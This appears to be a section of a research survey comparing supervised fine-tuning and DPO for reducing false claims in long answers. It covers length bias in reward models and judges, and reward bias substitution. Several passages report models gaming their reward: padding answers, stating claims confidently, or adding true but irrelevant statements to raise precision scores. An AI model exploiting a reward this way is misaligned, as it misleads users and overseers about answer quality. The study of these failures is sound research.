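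With DPO, a developer can still put new facts into the preferred answers. Gu and colleagues tried this by giving the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. As in the FLAME pilot, training made the model less accurate, and its ANAH-v2 score fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. Across the 177 test questions, correct sentences rose from 461 to 877, but incorrect ones rose from 476 to 1,347. The model had learned to write the longer, more detailed answers that a document makes possible, but it had no document at test time.

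## Which does more when both are applied to the same text model?

When both methods were applied to the same text model, better supervised data did more in some tests and preference pairs did more in others. DPO clearly did better in the study that came closest to giving both methods the same material, but that study's supervised answers still contained whatever false claims the model had made.

### The same biographies under both losses

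In the FLAME pilot, Lin and colleagues used both methods to train Llama-2 7B on biographies that it had written either from memory or with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. Training covered 495 people, and the test covered 183 others.

| Training | Target or preferred texts | FActScore | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT | From memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
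| SFT | Retrieval-backed | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-backed, preferred to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The untrained model scored 55.4 when it wrote biographies with the passages in its prompt. These biographies were more accurate than the ones it wrote from memory, but training on them gave worse results, by 2.2 points with SFT and 18.1 with DPO. DPO did better than SFT when the training biographies were written from memory, and far worse when they were written with the passages.

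Lin and colleagues blame training on facts that the model did not know. Such facts hurt SFT too, but DPO probably magnifies the harm. SFT trains the model to imitate a whole biography, including the parts it could have written anyway. DPO trains it on the difference between two biographies of the same person, and here much of that difference was detail from the passages. After DPO, the model made more claims per biography (47.6, up from 36.4) but fewer true ones.

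### Changing the supervised data and the pairs separately

The main FLAME experiment used Llama-2 70B and varied the two remedies independently. The ordinary supervised set had 3,200 Open Assistant prompts with human answers. In the factual version, the base model's own answers replaced the human ones for the 1,013 prompts that asked for facts.

The ordinary preference set had about 18,500 pairs, and the SFT model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The factual version added between 3,315 and 4,211 pairs, each made up of the most and least accurate of several answers to a factual prompt. An automatic fact-checker ranked these answers.

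Lin and colleagues tested the four resulting models on the 183 biographies, on 241 fact-seeking requests from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact) and on 141 questions from FAVA, a hallucination benchmark. Each cell gives the FActScore, followed by the numbers of true and false claims per answer.

| Test set | Ordinary SFT data, ordinary pairs | Ordinary SFT data, factual pairs added | Factual SFT data, ordinary pairs | Factual SFT data, factual pairs added |
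|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 44.9 (23.7 / 30.3) | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) |
| Alpaca Fact | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 45.0 (23.1 / 28.7) | 43.9 (21.6 / 28.8) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) |
| FAVA | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 56.4 (27.1 / 23.3) | 55.0 (25.4 / 22.0) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) |

This design makes it possible to calculate what each change contributes. Let $y_{sp}$ be a model's score, where $s$ is 1 for factual SFT data, $p$ is 1 for added factual pairs, and each is 0 otherwise. The average effects are

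$$E_{\text{SFT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{10}-y_{00}) + (y_{11}-y_{01})\big], \qquad E_{\text{pairs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{01}-y_{00}) + (y_{11}-y_{10})\big]$$

The same calculation works for false claims. The brackets show the two differences behind each average.

| Test set | SFT data, points gained | Pairs, points gained | SFT data, false claims removed | Pairs, false claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
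| Biographies | 3.5 (3.0 and 4.0) | 2.1 (1.6 and 2.6) | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Alpaca Fact | 3.0 (2.3 and 3.7) | 4.1 (3.4 and 4.8) | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| FAVA | 2.3 (2.1 and 2.5) | 3.7 (3.5 and 3.9) | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The supervised data raised FActScore more on biographies, and the preference pairs raised it more on Alpaca Fact and FAVA. The pairs' advantage on those two sets came partly from adding about 1.3 true claims per answer, while the supervised data slightly reduced the number of true claims. The supervised data removed more false claims than the pairs on biographies and FAVA, and about as many on Alpaca Fact.

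The two effects differ by only 1.1 to 1.4 points on each test set, so chance could account for the ranking. The evidence that both changes helped is stronger, since all twelve differences in FActScore are positive. The gains also roughly add up, so a developer with this pipeline could benefit from making both changes. Together they raised the scores by 5.6, 7.1 and 6.0 points, while the separate gains over the ordinary pipeline sum to 6.6, 5.7 and 5.6.

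The ranking on biographies also depends on how many factual pairs the developer adds. In another run, Lin and colleagues built factual pairs from all prompts instead of only the fact-seeking ones. The biography score rose to 46.8, 4.5 points above the ordinary pipeline and a slightly larger gain than the factual SFT data produced. But the model became less helpful. A judge preferred its answers to the ordinary pipeline's 46.8% of the time, down from 51.7% with the smaller set of factual pairs.

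### Each remedy on its own

In both pipelines with factual pairs, those pairs had to compete with thousands of others that rewarded helpfulness. Lin and colleagues also trained models without that competition:

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Factual SFT | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO on factual pairs only | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
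| Ordinary SFT, then DPO on helpfulness pairs only | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |

The pattern is the same but stronger. Factual SFT gained 4.8 points on biographies, twice as much as the factual pairs, but gained nothing on FAVA. The factual pairs gained 9.6 points on Alpaca Fact, more than three times as much as factual SFT.

The biography test includes many obscure people, and human-written training answers may teach a model to write at length about subjects it has little information about. If so, removing those answers would help most on biographies. That explanation fits the scores, but Lin and colleagues did not test it.

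The helpfulness pairs made answers 22% longer on biographies, 64% longer on Alpaca Fact and 69% longer on FAVA. After training on factual pairs only, biographies were 5% shorter and answers on the other two sets were 21% to 23% longer. On Alpaca Fact, those longer answers contained a third fewer false claims than the ordinary SFT model's (19.0 against 29.0), so the improvement did not come from shorter answers. With both kinds of pairs, answers were 14% longer on biographies and 56% to 58% longer on the other two sets.

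None of the fine-tuned models matched the base model's accuracy on biographies. Lin and colleagues note that the base model scored 53.1 when given five example biographies in its prompt, though it wrote less, with 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims per biography. On this test, both remedies recovered only part of the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning.

### What FLAME does not separate

The SFT datasets compared in FLAME differ mainly in who wrote the answers, people or the base model. The SFT answers were not fact-checked, whereas a fact-checker chose the factual pairs. This makes the gain from the supervised data more impressive, but it leaves open how much SFT on fact-checked answers would have helped. The checker was also weak. Its ranking of answers by number of errors correlated at only 0.34 with the human ranking (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a better checker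 might have made the pairs more effective.

FLAME always applied DPO after SFT, so it can't show whether either method could replace the other. Each SFT model also generated and judged the answers for its own preference pairs, so changing the supervised data changed the pairs too. Some of the gain credited to the supervised data may have come from better pairs.

The benefit of the supervised data may also depend on the model. The same method did not help when Becker and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model whose own answers probably contain more errors.

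### Does DPO add more than a second round of SFT would?

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used fact-checked answers for both methods. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and taught it to reason at length before answering. For SFT, the model learned to imitate the answer that VeriScore rated most precise out of ten samples. For DPO, it learned from the pair of answers with the largest gap in precision, provided that they were similar in length.

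The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Across the six tests, SFT raised precision by an average of 10.9 points and DPO added another 11.9, but the gains varied widely by test. SFT added more than DPO on four of the six. DPO's average is higher only because of Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts, where DPO added 24.3 points and SFT 4.4. On the other five tests, SFT added 12.2 points on average and DPO 9.4.

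SFT made the answers less detailed, while DPO more than restored the lost detail. However, the DPO model's answers did much worse when GPT-4o judged them, especially on Factory-Hard, where their win rate was 30.1%. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would miss this.

The starting model wrote all the training answers and VeriScore rated them all, so neither method had an advantage from the source of its answers or the way they were fact-checked. But DPO came after SFT, which used 3,000 prompts, and trained on about 3,700 pairs drawn from another 4,000. No model received a second round of SFT on the best answers to those 4,000 prompts. DPO's 11.9 points could therefore come from the rejected answers or from more fact-checked training data.

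A run with DPO alone would have helped the comparison, but in early experiments the model could not reliably follow the reasoning format without SFT, so SFT was partly needed to make the later training possible.

GRPO reached almost the same precision as DPO, with more detail and a much higher win rate. But its reward also included a judge's preference, which was not a criterion for choosing the DPO pairs. In a run that rewarded precision alone, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%, so much of its advantage in helpfulness came from the reward rather than online training.

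### Imitating the best answer or comparing it with a worse one

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair comparison in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which already reason before answering, and used factual requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They had each model write eight answers per prompt and rated the answers with VeriScore. For SFT, they trained the model on the most accurate answer. For DPO, they used the two answers with the largest gap in accuracy, as long as their lengths differed by less than 10%.

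SFT and DPO each started from the same model, and DPO was not applied after SFT. Both used the same prompts, samples and fact-checker. The table shows the share of claims that the evidence did not support.

| Training | Biographies, 8B | WildHalu, 8B | Average, 8B | Average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 58.7% |
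| Online RL, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Online RL, all-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 37.7% |

DPO cut the error rate by 8.5 points on the larger model and 7.5 on the smaller one, compared with 1.0 and 2.4 for SFT. Both methods slightly reduced the 8B model's general ability, lowering its average on ten other tests from 61.6 to 61.2. DPO's advantage was much smaller on short questions, where it cut wrong answers by 3.4 points on the 8B model and 0.2 on the 4B model, while SFT made almost no difference.

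This is good evidence that a model can learn something from comparisons that it does not learn from imitation. When more than half of a model's claims are false, even the best of eight answers usually contains many errors, and SFT trains the model to repeat them all. In DPO, errors shared by the two answers being compared largely cancel out.

However, the experiment compares DPO with only one kind of supervised data. Choosing the best whole answer is crude because it keeps every false or poorly known claim in that answer. Recall Rewrite and NOVA are more selective. On LLaMA-3-8B, SFT on NOVA's selection did better on biographies than SFT on all the data followed by DPO. The Qwen3 result therefore favors DPO over imitating the best sample, but not necessarily over more careful filtering.

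The size of the SFT gain on Llama is also in doubt. Training on the best of eight or ten answers raised precision by 10.9 points on Llama, but almost the same recipe raised it by only 1.0 and 2.4 points on the Qwen3 models. The Llama model was also learning to reason before it answered, and its answers became less detailed. Those changes may account for much of the gain that seemed to come from choosing accurate answers.

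DPO reduced confabulation much less than online reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to DPO's fixed training set, which contains the original model's answers, errors included, while online training scores new answers as the model changes. But the VeriScore reward lowered the 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 54.7% to 42.2%.

The all-or-nothing reward avoided most of that loss, and the win rate stayed at 53.9%. This reward gives an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The online method helped only with a reward that measured accuracy. When the reward was instead a judge's rating of general quality, the error rate on long answers rose to 65.4%.

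DPO's advantage over SFT does not hold for every task. For code completion, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that SFT on the preferred completions alone matched the best method that used both halves of each pair, while DPO on the same pairs failed badly.

### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with full post-training on the base model OLMo 3 7B. They tested the developers' three released checkpoints, from after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also trained two models of their own from the same base on the small Open Assistant set.

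WildHalu:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 77.9% | 6,939 | 7 |
| Official SFT and DPO | 76.6% | 7,566 | 25 |
| Official SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 7,235 | 29 |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 77.9% | 7,830 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 82.7% | 6,730 | 40 |

Biographies:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Refusals |
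|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| Official SFT and DPO | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

On WildHalu, the supervised data clearly did more. Recall Rewrite made about 1,400 unsupported claims, compared with about 2,300 for the DPO checkpoint and 2,000 for the final one, as calculated from precision. It also made fewer supported claims than either checkpoint. Its average score is higher than theirs whether a refusal counts as fully supported, as zero, or not at all.

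However, the ranking on biographies depends on the rule. The first column below has the scores Becker and colleagues report, and the other two follow from those scores and the refusal counts.

| Model | Refusals fully supported | Refusals excluded | Refusals zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 34.7 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| Official SFT and DPO | 66.3 | 43.8 | 26.3 |
| Official SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 49.1 | 26.6 |
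| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 35.2 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 56.6 | 42.9 | 32.6 |

If refusals count as fully supported, the final OLMo checkpoint scores almost 16 points higher than Recall Rewrite. If refusals count as zero, Recall Rewrite scores 6 points higher than the final checkpoint, but standard SFT beats both. If refusals are excluded, Recall Rewrite and the DPO checkpoint score about the same.

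The claim counts are easier to interpret. The biographies from Recall Rewrite and the final checkpoint contained similar numbers of unsupported claims, about 4,200 and 4,500. The final checkpoint's biographies contained 1,130 more supported claims, even though it refused almost twice as many requests. When it answered, it gave about 18 supported claims per biography, versus about 10 for Recall Rewrite. The final checkpoint is likely to be more informative for someone who asks about a well-known person.

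These results can't show which method works better, because the two pipelines shared almost nothing except the base model. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the official SFT stage used about 2.15 million prompts and DPO about 260,000, while Recall Rewrite started from 3,468. The official SFT stage also began from a version of the model that had already learned to reason, not directly from the base model.

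The training answers also came from different sources. In a large part of the OLMo preference data, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers, and the developers used the worst one as the rejected answer. The developers aimed for general quality, not factual accuracy, and the final reinforcement learning used chat, mathematics and code. Recall Rewrite, by contrast, kept human answers and checked each claim against the base model's knowledge. The two approaches therefore still differ in who wrote the answers, how the answers were checked and the order of the training stages.

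Like the pairs that did so much harm in the FLAME pilot, the OLMo pairs took their preferred answers from a source that knew more than the model in training. Yet precision on biographies rose from 30.7% to 45.7% after DPO. The 200 refusals suggest a reason, though neither study tested it. Qwen3 32B may decline to describe an obscure person where Qwen3 0.6B invents a life story, and such pairs would teach a model to refuse.

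Higher precision did not always come with better recall of facts. In the developers' tests, the 7B model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 16.5% to 20.7% after DPO, then fell to 14.1% after reinforcement learning. The model's biographies became more precise during reinforcement learning, so it had probably become more selective about what it claimed rather than more knowledgeable.

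### A test that would separate the methods

A fair test would take one model that can already follow instructions, so that DPO could start without a round of SFT. The model would write the same number of answers to every prompt, and one fact-checker would rate them all. Every run below would start from that model and use that pool of answers:

| Run | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| SFT, random | One answer per prompt, chosen at random |
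| SFT, best | The most accurate answer |
| SFT, filtered | The most accurate answer, without false or unknown claims |
| DPO, best | The most accurate answer preferred to the least accurate |
| DPO, filtered | The filtered answer preferred to the least accurate |

Comparing "DPO, best" with "SFT, best" would show how much the rejected answers help, and comparing the two filtered runs would show whether they still help after claim-level filtering. Chen, Asai and colleagues have in effect made the first comparison and found a gap. The filtered SFT run would show whether better supervised data can close it.

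The effect of order needs to be tested separately. The developer could train a model by SFT on half of the prompts, then continue on the other half, once with more SFT and once with DPO. This would supply the comparison missing from the Llama experiment. Continuing with DPO from a Recall Rewrite model would also show whether the gains from better supervised data add to those from later training on factuality, which Becker and colleagues leave open.

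Some of the SFT runs should also have a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as DPO does. Each method would need its own tuning and several repeated runs, since many of the differences above are only a few points. A second fact-checker should score the results, and the report should give supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals separately.

Both methods should also get the same budget of sampled and checked answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalize better than reinforcement learning when it had a carefully mixed dataset and an equal budget of sampled answers. That work studied generalization, not factual accuracy, but an SFT baseline with one answer per prompt may likewise understate what supervised training can do.

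## Why do preference rewards favor longer answers, and what does length do to accuracy?

In the FLAME experiments, training on helpfulness pairs made answers up to 69% longer and biographies less accurate. Human raters and automatic judges often favor fuller answers and rarely check every claim. A model trained on their choices can therefore earn a higher reward by adding uncertain details, which raises the share of its claims that are false. Length does not have to reduce accuracy, but it does when a model runs out of facts it can reliably recall and keeps writing.

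### When does another claim pay?

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one costs $c$ points. If a claim has a chance $p$ of being true, adding it changes the expected score by $p - c(1-p)$. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Now suppose a model could make 20 claims about a person. Four of them have a 95% chance of being true, four have 80%, four have 60%, four have 40% and four have 20%. The cost of a false claim determines how many of the 20 are worth including:

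| Cost of a false claim, $c$ | A claim pays above | Claims included | Expected true / false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 20 | 11.8 / 8.2 | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 9.4 / 2.6 | 22% |
| 3 | 75% | 8 | 7.0 / 1.0 | 12.5% |

In practice, the penalty for false claims depends on how many the rater catches. A strict rater might take off 3 points for each false claim they notice but give 1 point for each one they miss. If they notice a share $q$ of the false claims, the average penalty is $c = 3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1$. The penalty is 3 if they catch every false claim, 1 if they catch half, and only 0.2 if they catch 30%. If they catch fewer than a quarter, the penalty is negative, so adding even a claim that is certainly false raises the average score.

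### Are the extra claims less reliable?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested how length affects accuracy by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), they report that precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

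These averages understate the errors in the added text. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the extra 400 words in the longest biographies had a precision of about 89.5%, and their error rate was nearly twice that of the first 100 words. Adding such claims would still raise the average score if the penalty for an unsupported claim were less than about 8.5 times the reward for a supported one. For a weaker model such as Qwen3-8B, only about a quarter of biographical claims were supported before factuality training, so adding a typical claim would lower the average score even if the penalty only equaled the reward.

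Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They put a false fact, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over the whole continuation it was slightly higher than normal.
- **A long preceding text makes accuracy harder.** They had the model write about a person's early life before a 200-word section on their career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5% whether the earlier text had 100 words or 400.
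- **The model runs out of reliable facts.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, covering the same topics overall. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model could divide its answer between two topics.

The third explanation fits best, though the evidence comes only from the outputs of a single model. In this experiment, asking for more words caused more errors, but length by itself had no noticeable effect. Training can also change the relationship between length and accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO, its answers contained more supported claims and had higher precision. Answer length is therefore a poor guide to which of two differently trained models is more accurate.

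### How strong is the preference for length?

Human preference data often favors longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a widely used public dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Some of that difference is reasonable, because fuller answers are often better.

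Presentation influences even experts' preferences. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than those ratings did. Clarity and completeness are real virtues, so this result doesn't measure length bias alone, but it does show that even an expert's preference label is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

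Automatic judges also tend to favor length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that grade medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. The comparison held the question and judge constant and accounted for which model wrote the answer. In simulated six-turn conversations, the score difference was 1.23 points. The study did not hold content fixed, so the judges may have been rewarding useful content in some cases.

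*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separates informativeness from correctness for judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but fell to just above chance when it was the wrong choice in half.

Reward models can learn the same shortcut. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained two reward models on the Anthropic dialogues and tested them on new pairs. The Qwen2.5-7B model matched the human choice 80.7% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 56.9% of the time when it was shorter. The Gemma2-9B model dropped from 80.9% to 47.6%, which is worse than chance. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs, so overall accuracy partly hid the problem.

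Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, pairing a wrong answer first with a concise correct one, averaging 171 words, and then with a padded correct one, averaging 477. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove length bias, did worse with the padded version and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over it.

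All five models also penalized doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and they preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Training on such rewards encourages a model to state its extra claims confidently.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes verbosity as a surface trait that correlates with high scores but doesn't cause real success. Training amplifies such traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

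### How DPO can amplify a small difference

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss still depends on length. The log ratio for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \rho(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose an update raises the log probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, their log ratios are 3 and 2. The gap of 1 lowers the loss just as if the model had learned what made the preferred answer better. If the shorter answer is the preferred one, the same update raises the loss. When most preferred answers are longer, training can therefore lower the average loss by making long answers more likely.

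The sum does not always favor longer answers. If training makes both answers less likely, as in likelihood displacement, the sum tends to fall more for the longer one. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured experimentally.

In tests by Park and colleagues, the DPO model's answers were about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected answers in its training data, even though the preferred answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones. The model's answers were longer still when $\beta$ was small.

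The best evidence that the loss itself matters comes from Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They used each set twice, once with ordinary DPO and once with their variant, SamPO, which randomly samples tokens from the longer answer so that both sums have the same number of terms. The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, instruction following, common sense, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The starting model scored 49.7.

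| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with ordinary DPO on pairs that favored the shorter answer badly damaged the model. SamPO used the same pairs and prevented nearly all of the damage by changing only the sum. On TruthfulQA, the score fell from 33.8 to 30.5 with ordinary DPO but rose to 36.4 with SamPO.

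SFT can lengthen answers too. A model that imitates long human answers learns to write answers of similar length, even on subjects it knows little about. But the SFT loss is lowest when the model's answers match the training answers, so it doesn't reward longer ones, whereas DPO has no such target. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the Anthropic dialogues, adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers reduced average output from 250 tokens to 41.

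### What happens when the reward counts only precision?

If length bias encourages doubtful claims, one response is to reward precision instead. This creates the opposite incentive. When $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are true, adding another raises expected precision only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{F}{T}$$

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. If 18 of 20 claims are true, adding one with an 85% chance of being true lowers expected precision, even though most readers would want it. Expected precision is highest when the answer contains only the claim to which the model assigns the highest probability. The FAITH model came close to this extreme, averaging 0.4 supported claims per biography.

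Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reward that has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

The first part is precision, except that the extra 1 in the denominator penalizes very short answers. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of ten true claims scores 0.91. The second part rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much the second and third parts count.

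They trained the Llama model with GRPO on different combinations of these parts. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers, and the win rate is again how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
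| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone leads to short answers, but in this run supported claims went up. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain this. The problem was relevance. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but barely addressed the question.

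Adding a reward for detail made this worse. Precision and detail both rose, but partly because the model added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. GPT-4o preferred the model's answers only 36.9% of the time. These answers contained more claims than the starting model's, so a preference for length cannot explain the low win rate.

The scoring rule from earlier has the same flaw, because it gives full credit to claims that are true but irrelevant. With a penalty of 1 per false claim, the run with precision and detail would score 27.8 points per answer, the highest in the table, while the run with precision and relevance would score 18.2. A developer therefore needs a separate check that the answer addresses the question.

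### Which remedies for length work?

Unlike ordinary preference pairs, fact-checked pairs often favor shorter answers, because removing false statements shortens an answer. A model trained on them with DPO can then learn to write shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. Chen and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. This may have helped the DPO model keep its level of detail, but it does nothing to keep answers relevant, and GPT-4o rated them poorly.

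**Length-normalized losses.** SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, compares answers by their average log probability per token, $a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$. In this notation, the loss that Raheja and Pochhi give is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. An answer no longer gains just by having more tokens, but nothing in the loss sets a sensible length either. When Lu and colleagues trained on the Anthropic dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged under 15 tokens. In one case the preferred answer offered to provide some links, and SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" Yet GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 78.9% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee a useful length.

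SamPO was less extreme, with an average of 113 tokens and a win rate of 82.8%. On the larger model trained on UltraFeedback, its answers were 339 tokens long, compared with 372 for DPO and 262 before training, so it removed about a third of DPO's increase. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) instead gives later tokens less weight in the sum, which reduces the influence of a long ending. This could be a drawback for factual answers, because a false claim near the end would count for less.

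Park and colleagues penalize length by subtracting $\alpha$ points of reward per token. They derive the matching DPO loss, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the quantity inside $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. The penalized models had win rates up to about 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries than models kept to similar average lengths by a larger $\beta$.

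A constant length penalty is based on the assumption that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, and that a constant penalty barely reduced the bias of their Qwen reward model. When they fitted the curve and trained the model to ignore it, accuracy was 73.6% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 65.7% on pairs where it was shorter. Overall accuracy hardly changed. DPO on pairs labelled by this model produced answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 with the uncorrected model.

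These studies measure win rates and scores on general benchmarks. None of them splits long answers into claims and fact-checks them, so they show that a developer can control length, but not that doing so reduces confabulation.

**Shifting the problem elsewhere.** A length penalty can even make a model less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They compared three penalty strengths, with four runs of each:

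| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The model can no longer gain as much from length, so training exploits another trait that the reward model favors, in this case confidence. Hedging adds length, and reward models score it lower, so it is an obvious thing to cut.

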